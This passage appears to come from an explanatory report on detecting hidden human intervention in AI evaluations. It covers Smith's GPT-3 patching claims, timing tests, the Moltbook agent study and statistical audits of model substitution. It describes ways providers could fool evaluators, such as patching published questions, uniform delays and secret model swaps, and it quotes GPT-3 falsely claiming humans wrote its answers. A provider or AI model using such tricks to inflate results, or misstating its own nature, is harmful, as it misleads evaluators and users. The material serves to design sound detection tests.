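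A direct test would have been to rerun the position on the same machine, with the same program and thinking time, while independent observers watched. If it had chosen the bishop move again, Kasparov's main argument would have failed. A different move would have been harder to interpret, because a computer that divides its search among hundreds of chips may not choose the same move every time, so the test would have needed several trials. IBM had only one full-size Deep Blue, and once it was gone, anyone who doubted the match could only study the moves and decide how far to trust IBM.

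### Tests of language models

Someone who doubts a language model's answer is usually in a much better position than Kasparov, because they can ask the question a hundred times, use another account or write new questions of the same kind. They lose this advantage when the provider withdraws the model or changes it without notice, or when a single attempt costs too much to repeat. Once First Proof's organisers publish a solution to one of their mathematics problems, a second correct answer also no longer shows that the system can solve that problem unaided.

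A search found no case in which a court, a regulator, a leaked document or a company's own admission established secret live answering in a test of a language model. Most accusations about such tests concern other practices. Meta, for example, entered a specially tuned model in Arena's ranking, and in 2022 critics suspected people of patching GPT-3 by correcting its answers to questions that had become well known.

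The absence of known cases at the leading laboratories is fairly good evidence against large, long-running schemes there, but weak evidence against a single brief intervention. Journalists played the main part in exposing Nate and Duplex, and part of their evidence was that large numbers of people were doing the work every day. A company that rewrote 30 answers in one afternoon would leave far less evidence.

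### Fraud law and the leading laboratories

Anyone who lies about such an intervention to raise money risks legal action. Saniger faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts. Quinn Emanuel place his case in a long line of US actions against companies that claimed their technology could do things it couldn't do, or could do only by undisclosed means. The blood-testing company Theranos, for instance, processed most samples on modified versions of ordinary commercial machines. The former head of Kubient, whom the SEC accused of fabricating results for an AI product, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports a ruling by Delaware's business court which signals that a company can be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting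 its AI as a working product.

The legal deterrent is strongest against a specific false statement, such as a claim to investors that a model achieved a score "without human intervention". A company that publishes the score without saying how the model achieved it is harder to pursue, although a misleading omission can also count as fraud. The law is also slow. Prosecutors charged Saniger almost three years after the article that exposed Nate. His case is the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement, according to Quinn Emanuel, so the limits of liability are still unclear.

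Nate differs from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models' general performance could not be the work of hidden staff. According to the government, Nate had no working AI to sell, so it needed people for practically every order. The leading laboratories' models answer enormous numbers of questions, often within seconds, which no hidden workforce could do. Many customers also use them on problems the companies have never seen.

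Hidden human intervention could still explain a particular result. A laboratory with a good model has less need to cheat than Nate did, but it would also need far fewer people to do it, and a slightly inflated score from a capable model would look much less suspicious than Nate's nonexistent automated shopper.

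## Did people rewrite GPT-3's answers in 2022?

People probably did not rewrite GPT-3's answers in 2022. In March of that year, the economist Gary Smith concluded that OpenAI had about 40 contractors correcting the answers of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. He withdrew the claim after a reporter looked into it. He had published his questions and many of the answers, so readers can check how far they supported his conclusion.

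### Silly answers, then sensible ones

In an article first published on January 3, 2022, Smith (*Chatbots*, 2022) described asking GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 answered twice that it is safe, once "That depends. Do you have a TV?" and once with a plain no. Smith also asked eight times why the number of times Donald Trump tweeted the word "great" was correlated with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later. None of the answers made sense, and one mentioned the prices of corn and krill.

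Smith tried again on March 18 and reported the results in *The AI Illusion* (Mind Matters News, 2022). GPT-3 now advised against walking backwards both times he asked. It answered the Pyongyang question every time by saying that there was no known reason for the correlation.

He then made up new questions. GPT-3 answered that a banana is easier to catch than an angry cat because bananas are smaller, and that a box is easier to catch because boxes are larger. Smith told one of his sons that people would probably fix these answers soon. The next day GPT-3 gave better reasons, namely that a cat is more agile than a banana and that a box stays still. Some vague answers had also become definite. Asked whether Smith should grade his students with random numbers, GPT-3 answered on March 18 that there was "no definitive answer" and on March 19 that he should not, because grades should depend on performance.

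A student had sent Smith OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The description mentioned a team of about 40 contractors who labelled data, and Smith inferred that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, then publicised the claim on his blog, under a headline about an army of humans fixing bad answers.

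### What the contractors did

OpenAI's contractors produced training data for GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the contractors wrote good answers to a sample of questions and ranked the model's own answers, four to nine at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the written answers to about 13,000 questions. It then trained a second model to predict the rankings and used that model's scores to improve GPT-3 further. The trained model later answered customers' questions without the contractors.

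Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, asked OpenAI about Smith's claim. A spokesperson replied that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote that he had been mistaken, although he was still puzzled that an answer could be evasive every time on one day and sensible every time on the next. Gelman added a correction, called his post misleading and changed the headline.

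The spokesperson's denial, if true, rules out live answering but not patching. Many of InstructGPT's training questions came from users of the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. A contractor could therefore have seen a tester's question and written a good answer to it for the next round of training. OpenAI told Playground users about this in a recurring notice, so the practice was not hidden. It could still mislead someone who later asked the same question to see whether the model had improved. There is no sign that this happened to Smith's questions.

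### Could it have been chance?

GPT-3 builds an answer by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. The same question can therefore get a good answer and a bad one within a minute. One of Gelman's readers repeatedly asked one of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. Some answers recommended the match, and others allowed either.

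Chance could easily explain the difference in answers to the staircase question. One of four answers was sensible in January and two of two were in March, so three of the six were sensible overall. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the date made no difference. There are 15 ways to pick which two of the six answers came in March, and in three of them both are sensible, so the one-sided probability is 3/15, or 0.2. With a probability that high, the difference is poor evidence of any change.

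The Pyongyang question is different. Smith got no sensible answers in eight tries in January and only sensible ones in March. He didn't report how many times he asked in March, but even if it was only twice, the same calculation gives 1 in 45, so something had probably changed. Chance is also a poor explanation for the question about grades, because Smith later said he had asked it repeatedly on March 18 and 19 and that the answer did not vary on either day.

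But a small probability in Fisher's test is only evidence that the system behaved differently on the two dates. The test can't be used to distinguish a person's correction from a new model or a different temperature setting. If Smith had asked the staircase question 20 times in each month and got the same proportions of sensible answers as he did, with five in January and 20 in March, the probability would have been less than one in a million. He would have known that the system had changed, but not whether anybody had read his questions.

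### A new model in the same week

Two new models came out between Smith's first test and his last. OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27 and made it the default. On March 15, three days before Smith's second test, OpenAI released text-davinci-002. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and highly scored answers from models.

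Another of Gelman's readers asked both the new version and its predecessor, text-davinci-001, Smith's questions. The older model's answers matched those Smith had received on March 18, and the newer model's matched those from March 19. So Smith most likely used the older model on the first day and the newer one on the second. He may not have noticed the change, since his article doesn't name the model and the Playground's default changed around that time.

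Smith thought up the banana question on March 18, when text-davinci-002 was already three days old. The better answers therefore can't have come from somebody reading his questions, unless the model's makers altered it overnight to include a correction for him and didn't announce the change.

The model could also have produced the unvarying answers Smith observed without human help. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 put much of its probability on a few stock replies. In one example, after starting a new line, the model was more than 50% likely to continue with a blank line and the words "There is no". A model like this will often repeat itself word for word, as a person reading from a script would.

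Some evidence did look like patching. One user repeatedly got the exact answer Smith had received about adding sour milk to grape juice, even at the highest temperature. The answer was still no when the user replaced sour milk with sour cream, but it became a vague remark about personal preference when the user replaced grape juice with wine. The user thought people had supplied some of the answers. Smith had drawn the same conclusion when GPT-3 chose a match over a bat for starting a campfire but would not choose between a match and a box. These comparisons are sensible, but a handful of them shows very little, since an unpatched model can also get one question right and a similar one wrong.

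On March 28 Smith asked about the random grades again, and GPT-3 gave a hedged answer again, that no one answer fits all situations. Two models with one fixed answer each don't fully explain this third answer, so he may have used another version or different settings. But patching explains it even less well, because somebody who had fixed the answer on March 19 would have had no reason to make it worse.

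### Checking more of the old failures

If OpenAI had been quietly fixing embarrassing answers, it would have had good reason to fix those published by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of GPT-3. In August 2020 they published an article in Technology Review about its failures of common sense, along with their full set of tests. They ran the questions again on text-davinci-002 in June 2022 (Davis and Marcus, 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*).

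| Grade | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed answer | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| All tests | 157 | 80 |

The 2020 figures cover about 80 different questions, most of which the two men had asked at two settings. They found that the later model's mistakes were less bizarre, but by their strict grading it succeeded only slightly more often. It also got some questions wrong that GPT-3 had once got right. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the later model answered five in 2022.

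Smith had also tried two of the questions. In one, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette and regrets it. In GPT-3's completion for Smith, the cigarette made the lemonade taste even worse, and in its completion for Davis and Marcus, ash got into the lemonade. In the other question, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's answer to Smith was to eat in the dining room instead, and its answer to Davis and Marcus was to turn the table sideways. Smith had thought it likely that people had "hand-coded good answers" to such questions. A stored answer would normally come back in the same words, but GPT-3's wording differed between the two tests of each question.

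The retest is strong evidence against wholesale patching but weak evidence against patching on a small scale. If OpenAI had repaired every published failure, GPT-3 would have scored close to 100%. But with so few tests, the true change in the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18, and fixing five of the 80 answers would add only 6. Davis and Marcus, who had publicly argued that GPT-3 was unreliable, also graded the answers themselves. They ran the questions in June, so they could not test what happened overnight in March.

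The blogger Scott Alexander retried six of Davis and Marcus's questions, all of which GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and reported four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus objected that someone who retests only failures, as Smith also had, can detect improvement but not decline. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, by luck. It will get about 50 wrong on the first day, and if a critic repeats only those questions on the second day, it will get about 25 of them right. The model will seem to have improved a great deal overnight, even though it hasn't changed.

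### Asking GPT-3 whether it was human

Smith's article prompted Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, to try a more direct method. In *Soylent AI is…people!*, published by Mind Matters News, he described asking text-davinci-002 whether AI or humans were answering his questions. It answered that the work was done by an unpaid team of humans who picked pre-written responses and adjusted them by hand. Holloway found the replies too coherent for a machine and believed them.

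His transcript contains good evidence against this. At several points GPT-3 wrote the next question as well as the answer to it. In an exchange about grammar, for example, it wrote a question about why the team kept using bad grammar if it made them uncomfortable. GPT-3 was trained to continue a text, and the most likely continuation of an interview includes the interviewer's next question. Holloway supposed instead that the hidden staff had put in the questions to end a line of conversation, but a person pretending to be a chatbot would have little reason to play both parts.

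Holloway repeated the experiment. *AI Companies Are Massively Faking the Loophole in the Turing Test* (Mind Matters News, 2022) reports that GPT-3's replies now stated that he was talking to a computer. He decided that the human, if there was one, had become more wily. In January 2023, his *Found! ChatGPT's Humans in the Loop!* (2023) reported ChatGPT replies stating that OpenAI's staff edited its answers and might sometimes write whole ones, which he took as an admission.

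An answer is evidence only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. These models often produced answers that fit the assumptions in Holloway's questions, so they could easily have produced a claim to be human when no person was involved. A hidden person would presumably have denied being there. Holloway counted both a yes and a no as evidence of hidden people, so no reply could have changed his mind.

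One of Gelman's readers pointed to better evidence. The Playground could show the probability that the model had given to each word of its answer, and the reader argued that if people were writing the answers, these numbers would have to be fake too. This slightly overstates the case, because software can calculate the model's real probabilities for any text, including a sentence that a person has typed. But the model would probably have given low probabilities to many of the person's words, which an attentive user could notice. The display would not help detect patching, because a patched model still generates its own words and the probabilities are genuine.

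### A test that could detect patching

To detect patching, an evaluator needs questions the provider has never seen. Suppose she writes 200 questions of the same kind and divides them at random into two sets of 100. She asks the first set today and keeps the second secret. Two weeks later she asks all 200 in a mixed order, from the same account and with the same settings. Because she divided them at random, the secret questions should be about as hard as the others, so they act as controls.

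| What happened in between | First set, asked before | Second set, new to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About the same score as before | About the same score as the first set |
| The provider released a better model | Higher score | About equally high |
| People patched the old questions | Higher score | Little or no improvement |
| The provider trained on all its logged questions | Higher score | Probably a smaller improvement |

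Suppose the model originally got 60 of the 100 old questions right. If it now gets 85 of them right but only 62 of the new ones, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. If it gets about 85 right in both sets, the natural explanation is that the model has improved. The evaluator has to count all 100 old questions, including those the model answered correctly the first time, or she will repeat Alexander's mistake. She also has to write new controls for every later round, because the provider may have kept the ones she just used.

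She should also reword the old questions, for example by asking which would be harder to grab, a furious cat or a banana. If the model does well on the original wording and badly on the paraphrase, somebody may have stored an answer or trained the model too narrowly on that question. Repeating each question perhaps ten times would show how much the model's answers vary by chance. She would learn more from adding questions than from adding repeats, though, since a single question may be odd for reasons unrelated to the provider.

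Finally, she should record the exact model version, the temperature and the date. If the older version is still available, she can ask both versions the same questions on the same afternoon, which is how Gelman's reader found the likely answer to Smith's puzzle. A version name is only the provider's label, so it doesn't prove that the model stayed the same.

Even a clear gap between old and new questions wouldn't prove deliberate deception, because routine training on logged questions can produce the same gap. The comparison also can't detect live answering, since a person at the provider can answer a new question as easily as an old one.

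## Can timing and volume reveal a person?

A person needs time to answer a new question, so a fast enough reply shows that software wrote it. A slow or oddly timed reply is poor evidence of a person, because computers also pause. Edgar Allan Poe overlooked this in 1836 when he argued that a person was hidden inside the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine.

### Poe's argument

In April 1836 the Southern Literary Messenger printed Poe's essay on the Turk, which a showman named Johann Maelzel was then exhibiting in the United States. The essay (also in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*) lists 17 observations from his visits. The first is that the Turk did not move at regular intervals. Poe thought regularity was important to any machine and would have been easy to achieve, so he concluded from its absence that a person was playing. *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player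 of Mr. De Kempelen*, an earlier pamphlet, had already argued that the movements of a mechanism are "necessarily limited and uniform".

Poe was right that a person operated the Turk, but its uneven move times were a bad reason to think so. A machine that calculates its moves also needs longer for some positions than for others. Deep Blue, for example, spent far longer than usual on its disputed bishop move. Deep Blue also sometimes lost, although Poe had argued that a true chess machine would win every game.

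Some of Poe's other reasons were much better. Maelzel travelled with a man named Schlumberger, whom nobody saw while the Turk was playing. When Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, the exhibitions stopped until he recovered. Maelzel gave another explanation, and one illness could be a coincidence. But Poe reported the same pattern with an Italian who had accompanied the Turk's inventor, Wolfgang von Kempelen.

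Poe also described an experiment in which the cloth at the Turk's shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent, who sat at a separate table, took back a move within those two seconds, the arm stayed still. Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet changed the Turk's own board, so somebody else must have noticed the retraction. That inference was sound in 1836 because no machine could watch a chessboard then, but a camera could do it now.

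*Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* (Evans, 1939) confirms that Schlumberger was the hidden player. Two boys on a shed roof in Baltimore saw him climb out of the automaton in May 1827, and a newspaper published their story, but Maelzel denied it and the public believed him. Poe thought the player watched through gauze in the figure's chest. He was probably wrong, because a later owner explained that magnets in the chessmen moved small iron discs above the player's head. That leaves it unclear how Schlumberger knew that an opponent had taken back a move, though he may have heard it.

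### What an evaluator can time

A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on the security of shared AI servers, divides the total wait into the time to the first token and the gaps between later ones. The time to the first token mostly reflects queueing and the processing of the question, while the gaps mostly reflect how fast the model generates text.

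A person typing a reply live would be noticeably slow. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) puts average typing speed at 220 to 260 characters a minute, so a 3,000-character answer would take about 12 to 14 minutes to type. A model that delivers it in 30 seconds is more than 20 times as fast. The researchers used typing speed to flag participants who might be pasting in AI text, but many of the flagged replies turned out to be short answers from quick humans. An answer that is only slightly too fast for a typist is therefore weak evidence that a model wrote it.

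A provider can easily fake the pace of the text by letting a person finish the answer and then releasing it at the model's usual speed. An evaluator should therefore time the whole interval from sending the question to receiving the last word.

Irregular delays have many causes other than human intervention. One is prompt caching, in which a provider saves its work on a piece of text and so answers faster when the same text comes again. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches among all their users, so another user's earlier question could make an evaluator's next answer arrive sooner. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which software guesses several tokens ahead and the model keeps the guesses that match its own predictions. As *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026)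 explains, the number kept depends on the text, so words can arrive in uneven bursts without a person writing them.

### 2,000 questions in a minute

Suppose an evaluator writes 2,000 new questions, keeps them secret and sends them all at once, and every answer arrives within a minute. A specialist would need ten minutes for each question, or about 333 hours for all of them. Even 2,000 specialists working at the same time, with one question each, would need ten minutes.

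In general, if each of *Q* questions takes one person *t* minutes and the evaluator allows *T* minutes for the whole test, the provider needs at least *Qt*/*T* people. If *T* is shorter than *t*, no number of people is enough unless several can share one question. With a limit of ten minutes, the provider in the example would need 2,000 specialists. With a limit of 24 hours, it would need only 14 working without a break, or 42 working one eight-hour shift each, which a large AI company could find.

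Staff could instead correct the model's own drafts. If a person can check a draft in ten seconds, checking all 2,000 takes about five and a half hours of work, so finishing within a minute would require more than 300 people. But software could pick out the 20 drafts most likely to be wrong, and 20 people might each fix one in that time. This would add at most one percentage point to the score, which matters mainly on a test with a pass mark.

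The argument also depends on the questions being secret. If the questions have leaked, or the evaluator has used them before, staff can write the answers in advance and a program can return them instantly.

An evaluator can run a similar test with a single long task by making each step depend on the result of the last. Suppose a model has to repair a computer program in 200 steps and takes five seconds over each. Although the run lasts almost 17 minutes, a person secretly doing the work would have only five seconds for each decision, because nobody could prepare the later steps in advance. This works best on tasks that people do badly in a hurry. It would work less well with chess, because a strong player can often find a good move in five seconds.

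Some tasks require more reading than a person could do in the time a model takes to respond. A person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word set of contracts. If a model takes 20 seconds to correctly list every clause that conflicts with another, a machine must have done the reading. This is little evidence about other tasks, because a provider could leave the contracts to the model and send difficult mathematics to its staff. An evaluator who suspects that staff are answering the mathematics questions has to set a time limit on those questions too.

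### Testing at all hours

A service that secretly relies on people might get worse when they are asleep or ill, as Schlumberger was. An evaluator can check for this by sending comparable questions at random times, including nights and public holidays. Changes in accuracy are better evidence than changes in speed, because ordinary customer traffic also slows a service at busy times.

The test needs a lot of questions. If staff raised a model's score from 60% to 70% during office hours, the evaluator would need about 360 questions in office hours and another 360 outside them for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A steady score would also prove little about a company with offices in California, London and Singapore, where somebody could be at work at almost any hour.

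### The Moltbook study

In February 2026, Ning Li of Tsinghua University used timing to look for human involvement on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. Some of the agents' posts had become famous, including claims to be conscious, manifestos against humanity and posts about a religion called Crustafarianism. Li wanted to know how much of this came from the agents' owners. The second version of Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days.

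The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program with a "heartbeat" that activates an agent at set intervals, which Li gives as four hours or more. Each time, the agent looks at the site and may write something before going idle again. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who told it to post would make the timing less regular. Poe's first argument used the same reasoning, but it fits this case better because the agents did run on a timer.

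Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the coefficient is about 0.04. Another agent's intervals are 0.2, 0.5, 12, 1.3 and 6 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the coefficient is about 1.13. Li sorted the agents as follows.

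| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard and 54.8% were human-influenced. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify.

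#### Irregular machines

An agent can post irregularly without help from its owner, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, independently of the other times, the coefficient of variation over a long period is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts one time in five would score about 0.89, well into the mixed range. It would have to post more than three times in four to score below 0.5. Li's method is therefore likely to miss many autonomous agents.

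Real agents were even less regular than this simple model suggests. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million Moltbook posts over 40 days and describes a heartbeat of 30 minutes, not four hours. Counting both posts and comments, the study calculated the coefficient for the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end. For 99 of them it was well above 0.7, the study's threshold for calling an agent irregular. Yet the agents were plainly automated. About 26% of the intervals were shorter than one second, and the busiest agent acted 58,995 times with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. These programs worked in rapid bursts and then stopped, which produces a high coefficient without any human involvement.

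A large volume of posts shows that software wrote most of them, but does not show that it wrote all of them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports an account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one about every three and a half minutes, day and night. Its owner could still have written a few by hand, and somebody may have told the software what to write. Li found four accounts that produced 131,399 comments, nearly all on one day. Nobody typed those comments, but a person presumably decided to run the script that posted them.

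#### The shutdown

Li's main check on the method came from a security breach that forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. When the site came back, the agents' login credentials no longer worked. Li expected agents with attentive owners to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of agents overall.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% appears to be left over from the first version of Li's paper, which classed about that share of agents as human-influenced. The second version's figure is 54.8%, so the difference is about 33 percentage points, not 51. Owners also had to restore access by hand whether or not they wrote their agents' posts, so a quick return suggests an attentive owner, who may still have left the writing to the agent.

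The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours except during the shutdown, leaving ten intervals of four hours and one of 44. Its coefficient of variation would be about 1.5, so Li's thresholds would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but not intervals that span the shutdown. Agents that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would be especially likely to get the wrong label.

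The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of the restart. In one, human-operated agents came back first because their owners had to log them in again. In the other, automated agents came back first because they didn't need their owners to do this. Li uses the second account to explain why 47.9% of agents looked autonomous over the next few days.

#### Were the labels right?

Li acknowledges having no posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to test the labels on, so nobody knows how often they were right. A researcher could test this fairly simply by running 100 agents, prompting half of them by hand, and counting how many the thresholds classified correctly.

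Other evidence does little to confirm the labels based on timing. In the first version of the paper, dated February 7, Li reported that agents with irregular timing were more likely to post promotional material and to belong to accounts with no followers, and took this as confirmation. In the second version, neither content nor ownership was significantly associated with timing. Li now suggests that the three signals capture different kinds of human influence. That may be true, but content and ownership no longer support the labels. The share of agents classed as human-influenced also rose from 36.8% to 54.8% between versions, mainly because Li left comments out of the calculation and observed the agents for longer.

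Crustafarianism is one case in which the agent's owner has commented. Li attributes the religion to human prompting, partly because the agent that founded it posted irregularly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the owner said that it happened "while I slept", but the blogger suspected that a person had helped the religion along anyway. The owner's account doesn't confirm Li's attribution, but it doesn't refute it either, because the owner had reason to prefer the more remarkable story that the agent acted alone.

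Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Only four of the six founding agents had posted enough to classify. Since 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The timing is therefore weak evidence that people started these themes, though they may well have started most of them, and the breach had shown that outsiders could post as any agent.

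### Hiding behind a delay

A provider can disguise its timing by delaying every answer. In *AI or Human?* (2025), 34 participants judged whether a person or an AI was operating a robot, and the researchers slowed the AI's replies to mimic a human. The delay made the AI seem slower than the human, and participants complained of slow responses 53 times when the AI was in control and 37 times when a person was.

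A company could use the same trick to hide human intervention. If its model normally answers in 20 seconds, the company could hold every answer for three minutes while staff improved the few that mattered. The evaluator would see steady timings, so looking for odd pauses is a weak test against anyone who expects it. A strict deadline is much harder to defeat, because delaying the other answers doesn't help staff finish in time.

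Many models do their best work when they can reason for minutes or hours, so an evaluator who allows only 20 seconds may exclude human help but also underrate the model. A longer limit gives people time to help, so deadlines largely can't rule out human intervention in slow systems.

### What a short deadline rules out

If an evaluator sends thousands of new questions at once and allows a minute for replies, people can't practically answer many of them live. Steering the model is also impractical, because nobody could follow that many runs. Selecting answers by hand fails too, because with five attempts at each of 2,000 questions, people would have to compare 10,000 answers. People could still edit a few answers, and this is easier if the provider knows in advance which kinds of question matter most.

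Timing can't reveal work that people do before the questions arrive or after the answers are sent. Staff could patch the system between two rounds, submit the best of several versions, give the evaluator's account special treatment or report only the best of several runs, and every answer would still arrive at machine speed. A fast answer also doesn't show which model wrote it, so the provider could have used a different model from the one it sells.

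## Can statistical tests show which model produced an answer?

Statistical tests can show that a set of answers probably came from a particular model, but they can easily miss a few answers that a person has edited. They work best when evaluators can compare the answers with a trusted copy of the model or trusted samples of its answers. Outside evaluators have no copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

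The tests work because each language model has its own pattern of word choice. If someone asks a model a hundred times to continue the same paragraph, the continuations will vary, but some words will come up more often than others. When a service's answers show the same pattern as the reference model's, a person is unlikely to have written many of them. Researchers designed these tests to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly run a cheaper one. They did not try them on answers that people had secretly written or edited, so using them to detect or rule out hidden human intervention relies on inference.

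### Comparing two samples

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of data come from the same source. The evaluator picks about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia articles, and collects perhaps ten continuations of each prompt from both the service and the reference model. That gives about 250 answers on each side. The service and the reference model have to use the same settings, including temperature.

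The evaluator then measures how far apart the two samples are. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They average this count over pairs of reference answers, pairs of service answers, and mixed pairs with one answer from each side. The distance is the reference average plus the service average, minus twice the mixed average. If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and a mixed pair at 9, the distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8.

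Two samples from the same model differ somewhat by chance, so the evaluator needs to know how often chance alone would produce a distance of 8 or more. They can draw two fresh samples from the reference model, compute the distance between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 distances are 8 or more, the probability of getting a distance that large by chance is about 1.2%. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the evaluator would conclude that the service's answers don't follow the reference model's pattern. Another method, which needs no new answers, is to shuffle those already collected into two random groups many times and compute the distance between the groups each time.

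In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or set to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. It detected every swap between different models except those within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four. When a model had been trained further on only 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on computer code changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles, so a provider that trains its model on an evaluator's old questions will probably alter its answers to unrelated questions too. Those changes are useful for detecting patching.

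### What the audits found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's openly published Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own version, and each audit cost at most a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. The services may have changed in the more than two years since. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

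In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later audited 24 services from three unofficial resellers of closed models. They compared the services with the official ones, using a method that identifies a model by its answers to a fixed set of questions, and 11 failed. The "GPT-5" sold by two of the resellers answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The researchers also ran Gao's test on substitutions they had set up themselves, and it missed about 19%.

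These results are evidence against the resellers, and give no reason to think that OpenAI or Google swaps models on its official service. But an evaluator who buys access through an obscure reseller can't be sure which model they are testing, and the reseller is another company whose staff could intervene.

### Innocent mismatches

A service can fail one of these tests without deceiving anyone. In Epoch AI's tests of open models, the choice of provider caused more variation in scores than anything else. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

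Besides the cut-off answers and lost settings mentioned earlier, Epoch AI found other ordinary technical causes: some providers rejected requests when too many arrived, and some models occasionally repeated part of an answer until they ran out of space. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this comparison, so the scores differed more than the models' actual answers did. Providers also ran new models, which evaluators most want to test, noticeably worse than established ones.

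In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing commercial services with copies of open models that it runs itself. On 250 hard questions, some services running GLM-5.2 scored at most half as much as the reference copy because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Some services running gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of software tool use, while the reference copy scored 37%. Most services running DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy. Faults like these usually lower scores, so they are unlikely to explain why a service does much better than the reference. In a safety test, though, a broken answer might be counted as a refusal and raise the score.

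Deliberate but honest settings can also cause a mismatch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested services that ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B, including the developer's own. Some providers set their software to discourage repetition. If the test had not allowed for this, it would have wrongly flagged the developer's service in 27% of simulated audits of short answers, rather than 3.5%. Another provider, which openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests, failed 79% of audits of short answers and 99% of audits of longer ones.

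An evaluator who finds a mismatch should therefore first look for cut-off answers, error messages and differences in settings. If those don't explain it, the evaluator should ask the provider for its configuration and repeat the test.

### Why a few edited answers can pass

Gao's test compares whole samples, so it is poor at detecting a small number of changes. If a fraction *r* of the service's answers come from another source, spread evenly over the prompts, the distance is *r*² times what it would be if all of them did. If a complete replacement would give a distance of 8, replacing 5% of the answers would give 8 × 0.05², or 0.02, which random variation would easily hide. If staff edited two answers in 400, enough to change the result of some fairness audits and safety tests, the distance would be 1/40,000 of that for a complete replacement.

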